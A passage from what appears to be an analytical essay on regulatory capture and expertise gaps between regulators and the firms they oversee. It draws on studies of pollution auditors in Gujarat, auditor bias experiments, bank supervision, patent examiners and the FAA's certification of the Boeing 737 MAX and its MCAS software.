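Kwak expects cultural capture to matter more when the subject is more complex and the agency is less able to handle it, because people who can't choose between two theories on the merits rely on cues about who is speaking. Each influence plausibly grows for a different reason: in a specialised field, hardly anyone outside the industry shares the officials' training, the experts' credentials are more imposing, and officials need more meetings to have things explained. Information capture adds to the effect, because officials overloaded with information rely more on mental shortcuts.

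The theory is very hard to test. The experiments Kwak describes mostly involve students and small sums of money, and none has officials judging a firm against a written standard. Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, since people have several reasons for believing what they do. An official who favours light regulation may have picked up that view from bankers or held it all along. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, called this the hard part of writing the paper. Even basic data are hard to obtain. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, gives the example of how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

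Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the EPA, who often join to protect the environment. Observers often cite the EPA as an agency that industry has not captured, yet Wagner's evidence of one-sided influence comes from the EPA. If Kwak and Wagner are both right, recruiting people with a protective outlook gives an agency some defence against cultural capture but little against information capture.

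### Judging engineers instead of aircraft

Wagner and Kwak both treat deference as a failure, but the sociologist John Downer argues that regulators of advanced technology cannot avoid it (*Watching the Watchmaker*, a 2009 working paper that later appeared as *Trust and technology*, 2010).

Downer begins with a test that looks simple: to certify a jet engine, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. Nobody can afford to destroy many engines, so the FAA wants each test to recreate the worst case, and somebody has to decide what that is. In most modern engines it is the stress on the leading edge of a fan blade, but a heavier or faster bird may shift the danger to the root of the blade. The testers fire the bird at 200 knots, although critics point out that aircraft may fly at 250 knots below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that the slower bird is the harder test, because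 the blade then absorbs the heaviest slice of the bird at the worst angle. The pilots' association doubts that anyone has proved this.

Materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists all contribute to these decisions, but none of them can settle the dispute, which concerns only one of the many tests an engine must pass. The engine is only one system in the aircraft. Downer concludes that nobody can certify an aircraft just by checking it against rules, because someone has to judge whether the tests represent what will happen in flight. That judgement depends on tacit knowledge, which engineers gain by working on a system and can't fully write down. FAA staff don't do that work, and Downer says they would be badly placed to judge the technology even with infinite resources.

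The FAA therefore leaves much of the judging to the manufacturers' own engineers, most of all where the technology is newest. On the Boeing 747-400, the FAA branches responsible for advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75% to 95% of test plans, while branches in less innovative fields, such as aircraft structures, delegated the least.

Even if the FAA cannot tell whether an analysis of a flight-control system is sound, it can still find out whether the engineer who signed it is competent, honest and respected by colleagues. Downer calls judging the people in this way second-order regulation. Officials need to know enough to talk seriously with specialists, but not enough to do the specialists' work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise. Officials who have it hear gossip, learn reputations and notice when important people doubt a design.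 A regulator at Britain's Ministry of Defence described a similar sense of which companies' teams were fit for safety-critical work and which "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine". In 1998 the US National Research Council advised the FAA to concentrate on manufacturers' design teams and processes instead of trying to find problems in specific designs.

Second-order regulation makes the regulator's independence less valuable than it appears. The public trusts the FAA because it doesn't belong to the manufacturer, but the manufacturer's own employees make the technical judgements, and the FAA only vouches for those employees. Official reviews have largely dismissed this conflict of interest, arguing that manufacturers also want safe aircraft. Downer finds this credible, and cites the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, whose accidents in the 1970s and 1980s were a financial disaster for its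 maker. But if self-interest were enough, FAA certification would be unnecessary. Manufacturers also stake their survival on new models, which may affect how much risk they accept, and engineers are unlikely to be the most impartial judges of a system they helped to build.

Judging people can catch a careless or dishonest engineer, but not a mistake that the whole profession shares or that a capable team makes in good faith. Nothing in the NTSB's account of the 787 battery suggests that Boeing's engineers were the wrong people to trust. Downer describes a related problem. The FAA and the industry define a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash, which makes it hard to argue for equipment that would help passengers survive a crash, such as the smoke hoods, sprinklers and backward-facing seats that campaigners have long asked for.

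It is unclear how much of this deference is unavoidable. Downer shows that rules can't replace judgement, but not that the judgement has to come from the manufacturer. The battery researchers who could have helped the FAA with the 787 didn't work for Boeing. The FAA also tried to build its own group of national specialists. It identified 23 areas where it needed one, but authorised only 11 posts and filled eight. The FAA therefore hasn't tested how far in-house expertise could go, and part of what Downer regards as a barrier of knowledge may be a shortage of staff.

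The cues that Downer's regulators rely on are also uncomfortably close to the status and relationships that Kwak describes. A good reputation among colleagues is useful evidence when it reflects competence, but it can also come from confidence or charm, and then it misleads. A regulator can tell the difference only by finding out later who was right. Airliners fly so much that bad judgements tend to come to light, but many technologies provide far less feedback. In a later paper, Downer argued that the way engineers manage reliability in aviation is highly specific to that field, and that its success should not reassure anyone about similar calculations for nuclear power.

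### What a more distant regulator would lose

If a regulator has to know the people in an industry, keeping its distance has a drawback. The legal scholar Dorit Reiss has defended close relationships between regulators and industry on similar grounds. In *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries*, Reiss and Mills (2017) examine the FAA's voluntary disclosure programmes, in which airlines and other firms report their own violations and can usually expect lighter treatment in return. They argue that collaborative regulation often needs information to flow freely, which requires trust, and that this matters even more in complex and high-risk industries.

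FAA inspectors see only a small part of what an airline does, and airlines would soon stop admitting faults if the agency fined them every time. A hostile regulator might hold firms to a higher standard but would have less information about whether they met it. In McCarty's model, firms facing a hostile agency also invest less in regulating themselves. According to the CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative*, financial regulators depend on firms that know more than they do, and it is difficult to say objectively whether the resulting relationships are essential or corrupting.

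This doesn't fully answer Kwak, who doesn't deny that officials learn from contact with industry but thinks that contact also affects how they weigh what they learn. A meeting that informs an official can also make them less detached. Voluntary disclosure also narrows the information gap more than the expertise gap, because the firm that reports a fault often also explains how serious it is.

The argument barely applies to Wagner's account, in which the EPA already has plenty of information and works closely with industry. The harm there comes from the absence of other participants. More trust might reduce the paperwork if firms stopped preparing for lawsuits, but it could also move more of the discussion into private meetings.

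Reiss and Mills have a stronger case against simply keeping regulators and firms apart. A less drastic arrangement would have some officials receive disclosures and work with the firm, while others with no such relationship decide on approvals. The second group would then have the facts but would still need enough expertise to interpret them without the firm's help.

Dockets and interviews are good evidence of how officials reached a decision and what they thought they were doing. An EPA official's statement that the agency seeks industry's help because it doesn't understand what it is regulating is direct evidence of an expertise gap. But these sources can't show whether closeness between regulators and firms does more good than harm, because that depends on the size of each effect. For example, a docket can't establish whether inspecting a tank seal once a year was enough. That would require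 measuring how much the tanks leaked and how much of the leakage more frequent inspections would have caught. Testing Kwak's claim would require officials with and without ties to a firm to judge the same evidence.

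## Experiments and statistical studies of auditors and inspectors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came close to having auditors with and without ties to a firm judge the same evidence. Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the scheme the experiment covered, each plant chooses and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution board.

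Under the system's strict formal rules, an audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed inaccurate reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

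The economists and the board changed the arrangement at a randomly chosen half of 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. At these plants, the economists assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from independent engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

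Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors there. The researchers could therefore compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the plant. For suspended particulates, the dust and droplets in chimney gas, auditors under the old rules reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit. The repeat measurements put 59% of them over it. A suspiciously large share of the auditors' readings also fell just below the limit:

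| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared readings by the same firm under each set of rules and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when the terms of the job changed. They had little or no expertise gap, so more training would probably not have helped much.

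By the Carpenter and Moss test, the plants had captured their auditors. The law set the standard, independent measurements showed that the auditors' reports departed from it in the plants' favour, and the plants could reward a lenient auditor with more work. The evidence for this reward is indirect, since the researchers inferred it from prices and interviews and did not observe any deals. The pollution board, by contrast, believed that the audits were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, but it could not tell which plants were hiding something.

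Plants whose auditors became more honest also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants audited under the old rules (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of readings). A few extremely dirty plants in the old-rules group account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

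The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. This fits the way the board punished violations, which gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to clean up. The board rarely threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit.

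The experiment cannot show which changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced nearly all of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but this comparison is over time and was not part of the random design. Higher fees alone would probably not have worked, since auditors could have kept the extra money, as the regulator does in the soft capture model. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. According to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, published by the IGC, a research centre that helped fund the experiment, Gujarat's board issued new audit guidelines in January 2015 that include random assignment, fees that plants cannot negotiate, and random checks.

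Repeat measurements work in Gujarat because a second team can get the right answer without the plant's help. They are good at catching false readings but would not reveal that everyone is running the wrong test. A second team that repeated the 787 nail test would probably have got the same reassuring result.

### What inspectors know about the plants

The same four economists ran a second trial in Gujarat, this time with the pollution board's own inspectors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They doubled the rate of inspection for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to allocate the extra visits at random. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials, every plant in the group was due a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. An engineer and a scientist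 from the board carried out each inspection.

Doubling the number of inspections improved compliance only slightly. The random visits also turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits the board's staff chose. To estimate the effect of the staff's choices, the economists built a model of the board's behaviour and fitted it to the results. In the model, half the plants receive less than one chosen inspection a year, while those the board expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. Simulations suggest that inspections chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number allocated at random.

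That threefold figure depends on the model, which assumes that the board tries to reduce pollution as much as it can. A captured board might instead use its discretion to leave its friends alone. But the finding that chosen visits caught more extreme violators does not depend on this assumption, and it is hard to reconcile with a board that mainly protects the worst polluters. The staff did well even though their information about pollution was poor, as Duflo and colleagues also found.

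Random selection is often proposed as a way to prevent favouritism, and the two Gujarat experiments suggest when it helps. Assigning auditors at random stopped plants from using their choice of auditor to get lenient reports, whereas assigning inspections at random took discretion away from officials who had useful knowledge, mostly about which plants to suspect. The inspection trial provides little evidence on whether those officials understood a plant as well as its own engineers did.

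### Bias that auditors do not notice

Kwak's bank regulators sincerely believed what the banks told them, unlike an auditor who invents a pollution reading and knows it is false. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether a conflict of interest can change what people believe as well as what they report.

Their first experiment gave five accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company in question had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. The researchers chose problems for which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a company paid $200 million for a loss-making American football team whose debts exceeded its assets by $12 million. The company recorded the $212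 million difference as goodwill, an asset representing what a buyer pays beyond the value of everything else it acquires.

Auditors who imagined working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The difference is modest and the evidence for it is not overwhelming (p = 0.037), but it is notable because the client was imaginary and nobody's income depended on the answer. The auditors also had reasons to be on their guard. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

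The auditors' years of experience made no difference to their answers in this experiment, although the average was only five years, so the sample had few veterans. The client's influence was also no weaker when auditors worked out their own valuation before seeing the company's rather than after, even though doing so is a sensible precaution against being led by the firm's account.

The second experiment looked at private beliefs. In groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each, 112 paid volunteers negotiated the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the advisers gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors. The panel valued the company at $14 million. On average, the sellers' advisers valued it at $17.6 million and the buyers'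 advisers at $9.8 million.

How the advisers were paid for their advice made no significant difference to these private valuations, and those on a flat fee were biased too. The advisers also underestimated their own bias. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but their valuation was $4.2 million below the panel's.

In a third experiment, with another 112 volunteers, every adviser received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well advisers knew their clients. Some advisers never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about hobbies and home towns. The gap in private valuations persisted, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and personal contact did not clearly widen it. Advisers who never met their clients were somewhat less biased than the rest, but the difference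 could be due to chance. When advisers were offered a bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the panel's, 57% took it, but only 25% of all advisers were that close.

This gives some support to Kwak's view that people can adopt a client's outlook without noticing, but not to the part about relationships. It is only weak evidence against that part, because a few minutes of conversation is very different from years of meetings. Caution is also needed because the advisers, unlike safety inspectors, were supposed to take a side. Some may have repeated in private what they had said in public to be consistent, and $3 gave them little reason to reconsider. Nobody in these experiments faced punishment for a false report.

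Paying for accuracy seems to have helped in Gujarat but did not remove the bias in the laboratory. One plausible reason is that the auditors in Gujarat could become more accurate by taking the measurements they had been skipping. The advisers in the laboratory had nothing to measure and could only correct their own opinion, and they did not know how far off it was. If this is right, bonuses and penalties will work best on verifiers who know how to find the answer, and less well on those who depend on judgement, who are also the most likely to know much less than the firm. Moore and colleagues conclude that removing the allegiance may be the only reliable way to remove the bias.

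### Training, experience and familiarity

In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, private auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) introduce their study of what such auditors find and miss, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, with this case. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 for brands that bought from the factories, checking for problems such as child labour, underpayment and blocked fire exits.

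This study was observational. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, and each team needed someone qualified to lead it. Short and colleagues therefore compared audits of the same factory by different teams, adjusting for factors such as the year, team size and how many times the factory had been audited before. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
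|---|---|
| Each extra training course taken by the team's most trained member | 0.14 more |
| A team member with a graduate degree | No significant difference |
| A team member who had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, not the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| An all-female team, compared with an all-male one | 0.35 more |

The results on training come closest to measuring expertise. The company's courses covered skills such as interpreting national labour law and spotting manipulated payrolls. A team whose most trained member had taken nine courses was expected to record about one more violation than a team whose most trained member had taken two, a bigger difference than the one associated with who paid for the audit. A graduate degree made no clear difference, so knowledge of the particular job may matter more than general education.

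Auditors with more years at the company also recorded more violations, but each extra year added less. The rounded coefficients in the published paper imply that the count stops rising after roughly nine years. Short and colleagues had expected a pattern like this. They reasoned that new inspectors miss violations because they haven't yet learned techniques such as how to detect child labour when no children are present on the day. Experienced inspectors know these techniques but also feel more confident about letting minor breaches go.

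Teams with a member who had visited the factory before recorded about 4% fewer violations, even though that person should have known the site better. Returning auditors might have been friendlier with the managers or tended to look in the same places as last time, but the data do not show which. The effect is small enough that rotating auditors would do more harm than good if it meant sending people with much less training.

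The study's main weakness is that nobody repeated the audits. In Gujarat, a second measurement showed which auditors were wrong, but here the researchers could only count reported violations. A longer list may come from a more skilled auditor or a fussier one. Training might also lead auditors to report more of the violations they notice without helping them notice more. Short and colleagues checked whether the company had sent its better-trained auditors to worse factories and found no sign that this distorted the results.

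Most of the checks, such as spotting a locked fire exit, were also fairly simple compared with those on aircraft or banks. Training might make more difference where the product is harder to understand, but it might also make less, because no short course would bring an outsider up to the level of the firm's own specialists.

### Two regulators for the same bank

Bank supervision in the United States includes an arrangement almost as useful to researchers as an experiment. A state and a federal supervisor take turns examining many state-chartered banks, and both use the same rating scale. The schedule is fixed in advance, so neither supervisor can select the weaker banks.

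Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave to the same bank. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly undid this by raising ratings more often. When federal examiners were in charge, banks also reported worse loans, lower profits and more capital relative to their assets. Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners, which suggests that the federal ratings were often more accurate.

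State examiners therefore meet part of the Carpenter and Moss test, since their decisions repeatedly leaned towards the banks. It is less clear that the banks caused this. The economists traced the difference partly to the weight state examiners gave the local economy, and to some extent to their smaller resources. They found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient in the hope of a job at a bank. An official who goes easy on a local bank because the town needs its loans may be mistaken about the public interest, or may simply have a different view of it.

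The comparison shows that two competent agencies with access to the same bank and the same rules can reach different conclusions year after year, but not how much of the difference comes from knowledge. Better-resourced examiners may understand a loan book better, but federal and state agencies also differ in whom they answer to, and the rotation changes resources and accountability at the same time.

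### Favours or schooling

Many officials later work for the firms they used to check, or used to work for the firms they now check. Researchers disagree about how this "revolving door" affects officials' decisions. An official who hopes for a job with a firm might be lenient to earn it. But a firm might also want to hire the official who knows the rules best and has applied them most strictly, in which case ambition would make officials tougher and more skilled.

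Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found evidence of favours at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later move to firms that deal with the office. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them than to others. They were also more lenient toward other firms that might plausibly have offered them a job, and the extra patents were of lower quality, as judged by how often later patents cited them. Both findings count against the innocent explanation that examiners chose to join firms whose applications were unusually good.

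Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used a large collection of published career histories to track moves between American bank regulators and private employers. More regulators left for private jobs in periods of intense enforcement. If the jobs were a reward for leniency, fewer regulators would be expected to leave in those periods. The economists think this fits an exchange of favours less well than what they call regulatory schooling, in which officials build up knowledge of the rules that private employers will pay for.

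The two findings are compatible. The patent data link each decision to the official who made it and the firm that benefited, so they can reveal a favour to a single firm. The banking data link total moves to total enforcement, and those totals could easily hide a few favours. Banks may also hire more former regulators during a crackdown because they need the help. However, a patent examiner has considerable personal control over decisions that few others examine closely, whereas bank examiners usually work in teams, which makes a private favour harder to arrange. The patent study is the stronger evidence that favours occur, but it does not show that they are as common everywhere.

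Even on the more favourable reading, officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have some reason to prefer complicated rules, since simple ones would make that knowledge less valuable. Complicated rules also tend to widen the expertise gap for their successors. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that regulators were leaving sooner than they used to, especially the better educated. An agency in this position keeps training people for the firms it supervises and may struggle to retain enough expertise, even if every official behaves impeccably while there.

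The effect of banning moves to industry therefore depends on which reading is right. A ban should reduce favours like those in the patent office. But it would also make the job less attractive to skilled people who want the option of working in industry later, which might widen the expertise gap at an agency that already struggles to recruit specialists.

### How little of this evidence varies expertise

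The experiments changed who paid the verifier, who chose it, whom it worked for, or who reviewed its work. None of them varied the verifiers' expertise. The Gujarat audit experiment is convincing largely because the same firms, with the same skills, behaved differently under different rules. Moore and colleagues recorded their auditors' experience but could not assign it at random. Short and colleagues measured training and cite earlier research in which training affected how strictly government inspectors worked, but their own evidence comes from courses that the company had not assigned at random.

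Fremeth and Holburn (2012), in *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs*, studied reviews of electricity prices by American state commissions between 1980 and 2000. A commission that wants to change what a utility may charge has to support its decision with evidence, most of which the utility holds. Fremeth and Holburn argue that a poorly informed commission will find this expensive and tend to leave prices as they are, and their analysis supports the idea that better-informed commissions are more willing to act. This study, too, compares commissions that differ in other ways, and a commission that knows a utility well may also have grown close to it.

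The burden of proof usually falls differently in certification than in price regulation. The old price stays in place if a price commission does nothing, whereas a product stays off the market until the certifier acts. The certifier's ignorance should therefore hurt the firm. It may not if the certifier feels unable to justify a refusal to people who know more, as with the supervisor in Hakenes and Schnabel's model who accepts arguments he can't follow.

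The evidence that independence matters is fairly strong for verifiers who already know how to find the right answer, but much weaker for those who don't. Gujarat's auditors needed a reason to take a measurement, and a verifier who doesn't know which measurement to take would probably need more than that. The studies also don show whether independence and expertise reinforce each other. An independent novice may be as easy to mislead as a dependent expert is to pressure, but none of these studies compared the two.

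Research on credit ratings provides rare evidence about a complicated product. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Griffin and Tang (2011) of how a rating agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans and other debts. A business-oriented team issued the ratings, and an internal surveillance team monitored them. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate, and the differences between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Freedom from commercial pressure may therefore improve accuracy even when the product is hard to understand. However, both teams worked inside the agency, so the comparison cannot show how accurate an independent outsider with less knowledge would have been.

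## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, relying on many findings made by Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a sensor gave false readings, and flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The FAA's approval of the aircraft led to many investigations.

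### How the FAA approves a design

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. It approves the factory separately and gives each finished aircraft an airworthiness certificate if the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. After the crashes, the Secretary of Transportation appointed five experts to the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) describes how type certification works. The committee relied heavily on briefings from the FAA, Boeing and others in the industry, and was not asked to investigate the accidents.

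The manufacturer first briefs the FAA on the design, particularly anything new in it, and then applies for certification. The two agree on which regulations the design must meet. The manufacturer submits certification plans, which set out the analyses, inspections and tests that will show compliance. Inspectors check that the parts under test match the design, engineers make findings of compliance, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. A final board confirms that nothing in the plans is outstanding. The process typically takes five to eight years, and it took five for the MAX.

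The manufacturer must show that its design complies, and the FAA must find that it does. Delegation changes only who makes the finding. The employees who make findings for the FAA, known as designees, may not grant exemptions or approve unproven technology.

In 2012, Boeing asked the FAA to amend the certificate that had covered the 737 since 1967 rather than issue a new one, so the review concentrated on what Boeing had changed and what those changes affected. Boeing listed 12 significant changes. MCAS came under number 11, "system revisions", but was not named. The experts the Special Committee interviewed agreed that applying for a new certificate would not have brought closer scrutiny. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA had followed its rule for changed products, but thought the rule dealt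 poorly with the combined effect of many changes and with how systems and crews interact.

### Whom the company's reviewers answer to

Boeing employees were already making findings for the government in the 1950s, when Boeing was certifying the 707, and the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave the FAA power to delegate. The Special Committee justifies the practice partly by staffing, since the FAA's aircraft certification service has about 1,340 staff, while the agency has about 7,500 private-sector designees. The committee also cites the expertise gap, saying that even FAA employees who came from industry can lose touch with its latest technology over time.

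An individual designee has an adviser at the FAA who watches and rates the designee's work. Under the ODA scheme, which Boeing adopted in 2009, the FAA authorises a unit within the company instead. Boeing evaluates and appoints the unit's members under FAA guidelines, and the unit oversees their work. An FAA team supervises the unit and audits it in detail every two years. A Boeing vice president ran the unit during the MAX programme. At the time of the Special Committee's report, the unit had 1,399 members, of whom 1,004 worked on engineering.

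ODA therefore put a layer of company management between the FAA and the engineers who made findings on its behalf. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, unit members had to try to resolve difficulties within the unit before involving the FAA's experts. They could contact the FAA directly to understand an approved method of showing compliance, but then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The panel thought this arrangement might stop engineers from raising concerns freely.

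ODA complicates Downer's argument that regulators can manage an expertise gap by judging engineers instead of aircraft. FAA officials need to know the engineers to do that, and ODA gave officials fewer chances to talk to them.

### How much the FAA delegated

The FAA can review any item itself rather than delegate it. It decides based on risk, considering how critical the regulation is, how earlier versions of the aircraft have performed, and how well the company has managed such work before. Much of this information comes from the applicant, so the FAA is more likely to delegate the review of a feature if the company describes it as routine. Other countries' regulators have published criteria, such as novelty, for what a company must bring to their attention, but the Joint Authorities panel could not tell how anyone had chosen what to show the FAA's Boeing office.

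People quote several percentages for the MAX, and most of them count different things.

| Figure | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 62% kept | Special Committee | 58 of 93 detailed certification plans that the FAA kept at first |
| 38% delegated | Calculated from the same figures | The other 35 plans |
| About 40% delegated | Joint Authorities Technical Review | Certification plans whose acceptance the FAA delegated at first |
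| 52% kept | Special Committee | 67 of 129 flight-test plans that the FAA kept at first |

The figures of 38% and 40% are evidently the same number, rounded differently. All of these figures describe the start of the project, and the FAA delegated more plans as the project went on. Every plan also counts equally in them, however much safety depends on it, and accepting a plan is different from finding that the design complies. Downer's figure of 75% to 95% concerns test plans for the computer systems of a much older aircraft, the 747-400, so heavy delegation is not new. But the Joint Authorities panel noted that the FAA doesn't seem to delegate the acceptance of certification plans widely.

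The percentages are weak evidence about MCAS in any case. The FAA kept the safety documents on MCAS at first and delegated them later. The Special Committee writes that the FAA retained approval of the flight-control system through the end of certification, but writes in the next sentence that the FAA delegated the task after several years. The second statement matches the Joint Authorities panel's account.

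### How MCAS changed

MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail that pitches the nose up or down. Boeing first wanted it for tight turns at high speed, where the MAX might otherwise have broken the rules on how an aircraft must handle. Moving the stabiliser made the control column feel heavier as the pilot pulled back. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had no concerns about this high-speed function when it worked normally.

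Boeing's flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour as the aircraft approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that situation too. The original software could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time, and only if the aircraft was also experiencing high g-forces. The new version could move it by up to 2.5 degrees and did not require high g-forces, which do not occur in a slow approach to a stall. The panel described this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

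MCAS now depended on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two sensors for this, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could set it off. It could also start again after the pilots had corrected it. On the Lion Air flight it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the stabiliser as separate safety issues.

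Aircraft engineers rate possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a worse rating means the failure must be less likely. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor, although the MAX needed it to meet the handling rules. An MCAS failure rated hazardous could have a probability of no more than one in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had met this limit partly by factoring in a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain unusual conditions at the time. This allowed the system itself to have a failure probability of one in 10,000.

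The allowance makes sense only if the failure is much less dangerous in ordinary flight. On both accident flights, the trouble began soon after take-off. The panel said the allowance was not a standard way to show compliance, and that the figure came from guidance intended for choosing flight tests.

The safety analysis also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would have moved only about 1.1 degrees before the pilots stopped it. Without intervention, it would move the full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds.

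The four-second figure came from the FAA's own guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The panel found no studies to support it. The three-second reaction time went back at least to 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events they expected. The crews of both accident flights also had to deal with several warnings at once. The guidance required manufacturers to justify the time they assumed pilots would take to recognise a failure only if it was less than one second.

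The FAA had supplied the optimistic assumption itself, so Boeing did not need to persuade the agency to accept it. As with the 787 battery, the firm and its verifier shared a mistaken belief, but Boeing had some reason to doubt this one. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) discusses a test in which a Boeing pilot took about 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result catastrophic.

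Pilots could not easily prepare for an MCAS malfunction because most of them did not know the system existed. The draft operating manual had described it, but the description was removed during certification. Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which made the aircraft more attractive to airlines. The FAA approves the main flight manual but not the operating manual, where Boeing put most of its procedures, so Boeing could change those procedures without FAA approval.

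### What different parts of the FAA knew

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but that the information had reached it in fragments, through groups that weren't in contact with one another. A timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general supports this. It showed that FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS now worked over a wider range (Insurance Journal, 2020), but that the engineers responsible for certification had not been told (Courthouse News).

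| Part of the FAA | Its job | What it knew about MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test staff | Fly the aircraft and check how it handles | That it worked over a wider range than before |
| Certification engineers | Judge whether the design complies | A late summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, and plans that Boeing had not updated to show the wider range |
| Flight Standardization Board | Decide what training pilots need | Not its full function, which was no longer in the draft manual |

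The summary left out Boeing's assumptions, which were in the company's internal documents. The panel thought the FAA received the summary much too late to influence the design. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The Joint Authorities panel was the kind of qualified outsider that can help distinguish an information gap from an expertise gap. A former chairman of the NTSB led it as an independent expert, and its other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The FAA members had not worked on certifying the MAX. The panel spent two weeks reviewing documents at Boeing. It concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from the material submitted for certification how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far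 it could move the stabiliser.

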